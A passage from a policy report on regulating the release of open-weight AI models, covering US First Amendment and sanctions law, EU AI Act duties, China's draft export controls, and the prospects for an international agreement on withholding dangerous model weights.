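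A weights file fits this description fairly well, because it is complete when the developer posts it and can be downloaded without the developer's involvement. A hosted model fits less well, because it generates each answer on request. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over Fable argued that even a hosted model and its answers are informational materials. If a court accepted that argument, the exemption would almost certainly protect published weights too.

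The government could reply that people run weights like a machine rather than read them like a book. No court has settled the point for AI models, but two federal courts relied partly on the exemption in 2020 when they stopped the Trump administration from restricting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government had argued that it was regulating a business, not the videos.

Even under a broad exemption, the government could still stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service or signing the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of large hosts.

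Congress can also change its own exemption. After the courts blocked the TikTok restrictions, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A statute on dangerous Chinese models would have a better chance in court than an emergency order, at least if it named a security problem and left Americans free to use other models.

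### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech without a strong reason, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make speakers get permission first. Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, so that the system can survive if a court decides that weights are speech.

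The closest precedents come from disputes over software. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon for export purposes. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

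Weights are harder to defend on this reasoning than source code, which a programmer can read and learn from. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and see what the developer meant. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and they publish altered versions to make a point about safety. A court might protect that exchange among researchers while treating the weights themselves mainly as a tool.

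The government can sometimes regulate software even when it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, an appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A limit on models that can build working cyberattacks could rest on the same argument. It would be harder to defend a rule that blocked a model because officials disliked its political answers.

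Licensing also raises the problem of how officials decide. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to act quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. If similar rules applied to weights, a regulator under MONITOR could not leave an application unanswered and would need a published standard, a deadline and evidence from tests. The June letter to Anthropic was not based on a public standard, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should supply one, with a defined process, if the government is going to switch models on and off.

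A fast process would suit developers, but it might not leave enough time for testing. Retraining a large model to find its worst case takes skilled people and many attempts. If the regulator had only a few weeks and had to prove its case, it would probably let through some models that it could not yet show to be dangerous. It could correct that mistake later if the model were closed, but not if the weights had been released.

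The First Amendment doesn't protect Moonshot and other foreign companies abroad, but it does protect their American users. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office deliver communist propaganda from overseas only to people who asked for it, because the law burdened their right to receive it. An American researcher who wanted to download a banned Chinese model could make a similar claim. The government would answer that a model, unlike a pamphlet, can be used to hack into a bank.

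## Open weights in the European Union, China and international talks

A licensing law in the United States would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so its effect on what open-weight models can do would depend partly on other governments. The European Union already regulates models offered in Europe, wherever they were developed. In October 2026, China began requiring its developers to register some releases.

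### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of such a model's developer, or "provider", depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses what the Act calls "systemic risk".

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
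|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

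CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that, to qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, release it under a free and open-source licence, and make no money from it. Kimi K3 would probably fail to qualify because its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

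The exemption mostly removes duties to supply information, which makes sense because a developer that publishes a model has already made much of that information public. But publication doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate models trained with less. K3 probably crossed the threshold, but it was close enough that Moonshot could dispute this.

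Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under the code, developers should build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This is close to the worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Özcan and colleagues worry that closed models could face rigorous scrutiny in Europe while equally capable open ones get very little. They want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have its network of outside evaluators develop tests specifically for open weights.

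### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties for the modified model. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for this at one-third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, but CADE notes that the AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

One-third of the original model's training compute is a high threshold. If K3 took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a modifier would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to restore dangerous biology knowledge to a filtered model they had trained on 550 billion. Reaching one-third would have taken 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as many.

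The rule therefore applies to companies that substantially redevelop a model, and almost never to someone who removes its safeguards. This spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. But it leaves the original developer as the only provider, even though that developer can no longer control the modified copies.

A developer can also try to avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company then builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights from companies based in the EU. A small European firm that ignored such a clause could face both a licence dispute and duties meant for the developer. It would have to meet those duties without the developer's training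 records.

### What the Commission can order after release

The Act treats offering a model for direct download as placing it on the market, so a developer can't avoid the Act by posting weights without selling anything. According to the Commission's 2025 timetable, as reported by EUbusiness, duties for new models began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, so it counts as a new model. Meta released Llama 4 that April and so has until the 2027 deadline for that model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal left the dates above unchanged.

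The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since August, so the EU's courts have not had time to settle how they apply to published weights.

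If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3, existing copies would remain, but European hosts might stop offering the model, which would reduce its use. The threat of a fine could have more effect before a model is released. It would most affect Mistral, which is based in Paris, and least affect a Chinese company with few European customers and no European assets.

Developers do not need the European Commission's permission to publish a model's weights. But they must notify the Commission when they are training a model with systemic risk, which gives officials a chance to ask about their plans for the weights before any release.

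### Why Beijing has let its developers publish

The premise that another developer will publish whatever one withholds depends most on Chinese policy, because that other developer has usually been Chinese. The Chinese government could stop such releases, so *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that officials must have considered the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

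Webster thinks that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees because the next of the speech's four points was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and because the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

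Open release has served China well so far. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes how open release lets government offices, banks and the armed forces run models offline on secret data, without the risk that a foreign supplier will cut them off. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models, and it makes up for some of the country's shortage of computing power because developers abroad improve the models for free. The companies also have their own reasons to publish weights. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter that market.

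Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change China's policy on open models. People in China must verify their identity to get online or reach a large audience, so the state could probably trace anyone who used an open model to organise a revolt. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to change the policy. When Webster wrote in August, British and American testers had found Chinese models well behind the best closed ones at hacking. Two weeks later, Z.ai published the much stronger GLM-5.3.

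A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that Beijing has reason not to worry about open-weight models, because most people can't afford to run the largest ones at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which can, already has better models. This argument is more reassuring about war between states than about crime, because criminals can rent the computers they need.

### Signs of a tighter policy

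Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. ByteDance doesn't release the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells its Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release the weights in full and managers who wanted revenue from the API. In early July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

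Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. At a meeting the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three. Basic open-source technology would go through a simple filing process, frontier technology would face a security assessment and real export controls, and technology that bears on national security would in principle not be openly released. Huang Li would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, Huang's rule would cover every leading programming model, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

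On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays an explanation of the proposal from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A large model would fall under the controls if it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had more than two trillion weights, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" would need a licence whatever their size, and exporting models trained on "core data" would be illegal.

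The draft restricts open weights much less than these thresholds suggest. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation that open-source releases would get automatic licences, so a company could in effect publish as soon as it had filed. Technology that is already public and access through an API would be exempt. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, while public comments ran until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, the state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish. Moonshot also posted K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the interim system was in force, although the model's 2.8 trillion weights put it well above the size threshold.

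CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* nevertheless describes the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The automatic licence supports that reading. It doesn't hold back any weights now, but the government would learn from it who was about to publish what, and officials could later make approval depend on a test without creating a new system.

That may happen first with hacking. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. If officials decided that a general model with strong hacking skills belonged in the banned category, its developer could not use the automatic licence, which is available only for restricted technology. A successor to GLM-5.3 could be an early test of how officials interpret the list.

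China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover the decision to publish model weights, they could turn something like Chen's tiers into law.

A Chinese ban on publishing the strongest models would do more than any American licence could to weaken the premise that other suppliers will keep releasing strong open-weight models. New open-weight models would then come mainly from companies such as Amazon, Meta and Mistral, whose published models are weaker than the Chinese ones. The Chinese state could still use the withheld models.

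### What an agreement on release would need

Governments would first have to agree on which models to withhold, and their existing rules draw very different lines.

| Rule | Models covered | What the developer must do to publish weights | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Notify, test and reduce risks | Probably covered |
| China's October draft | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two trillion weights, or in the global top ten | Register and receive an automatic licence | Large enough, but exempt because it is already public |
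| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety report | Probably not covered |

None of these rules sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private. China's top-ten test would be especially unsuitable for this, because a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would leave the top ten once ten better models existed, while remaining just as dangerous. An agreement would need a fixed limit on particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen.

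Countries would need the same tests to apply that limit fairly. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long to write. They suggest that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The institutes would also have to agree on how hard to attack a model. If Chinese examiners spent $1,000 on retraining it and British examiners spent $100,000, the same model could pass in China and fail in Britain. Countries could share their methods and results without exchanging the most dangerous test material, which would help someone build a weapon.

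In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues also point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews how new technology affects the chemical weapons treaty. A similar board could adjust the limit as models and defences improve.

A ban on releasing models would in one respect be easier to check than a ban on training them, because a release is public, while a government can train a model in secret. But by the time inspectors notice a forbidden release, other people may already have downloaded the model. Inspectors would have to test each powerful model before its release, so China would have to let outsiders examine an unreleased model or trust American tests of American ones.

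A government could also break the agreement by letting someone post a model's weights anonymously and then claiming they were stolen. If examiners had kept a record of the tested model's weights, they could at least show which developer the posted weights came from. The agreement could also require developers to protect their weights to a common standard, which would make a claim of theft less believable.

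One country outside an international agreement could undo much of its effect. If an agreement cut the chance that each of five developers publishes a dangerous model from 20 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one release would fall from 67 to about 10 per cent. If it bound only four of them and the fifth stayed at 20 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent. This arithmetic underlies the view in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that tests would have to be global.

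### How far the talks have gone

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne. The channel could help if a model escaped or someone used one in a major attack, but it doesn't commit either government to withhold weights.

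Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree if both published frontier open-weight models. A limit on such models would now mostly restrict Chinese companies, so Beijing could see it as a pretext for holding back its industry. Hedlin therefore wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety targets, and wants closed developers to sell those developers the right to distil closed models. He also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

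Hedlin is probably right that equal sacrifices are easier to negotiate. But the plan would first increase the number of companies able to publish a dangerous model, and their customers and investors would have reasons to oppose a limit. If the talks then failed, the premise about other suppliers would be stronger. Tying the funding to strict safety tests would reduce this risk, provided the government refused to fund a capable model that failed them.

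The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a broader declaration, goes only slightly further. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The declaration therefore sets no threshold for withholding model weights. The United States and China, whose developers would most need to observe one, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

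### The objection from countries without their own developers

An agreement between the countries with leading developers could leave everyone else dependent on them. Anthropic's closed models went offline for every customer in June 2026 because of an order from the American government. A country whose tax office or hospitals relied on those models would have had no say in the decision, while one running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

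Many governments already rely on open weights for this reason. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes a CNAS index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their model, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both. Singapore's national programme, for instance, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. If developers stopped publishing weights, more than half of these 40 projects would lose their source of better base models.

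The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) adds that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, an American start-up that makes open-weight models and would gain if governments adopted them. Even so, the figure shows how few suppliers a country might have to choose from if it could use AI only through APIs.

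Open weights don't make a country fully independent, though. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan works, argues in a paper on European digital policy that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace Europe's reliance on American closed models with reliance on China. Beijing may also expect something in return. In July, 29 countries became founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the October draft promises the organization's members easier access to Chinese technology. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that receive the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

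The objection is stronger against a ban on all powerful open models than against a narrow limit on dangerous abilities. A government that wants a model to translate documents or answer questions about pensions doesn't need one that can design a virus, and a developer could publish a version with that knowledge filtered out. Hacking skills are harder to leave out, and a government may need them itself. Countries with leading developers could offer others supervised access to the withheld models, but a country that accepted would again depend on a foreign government to keep that access open.
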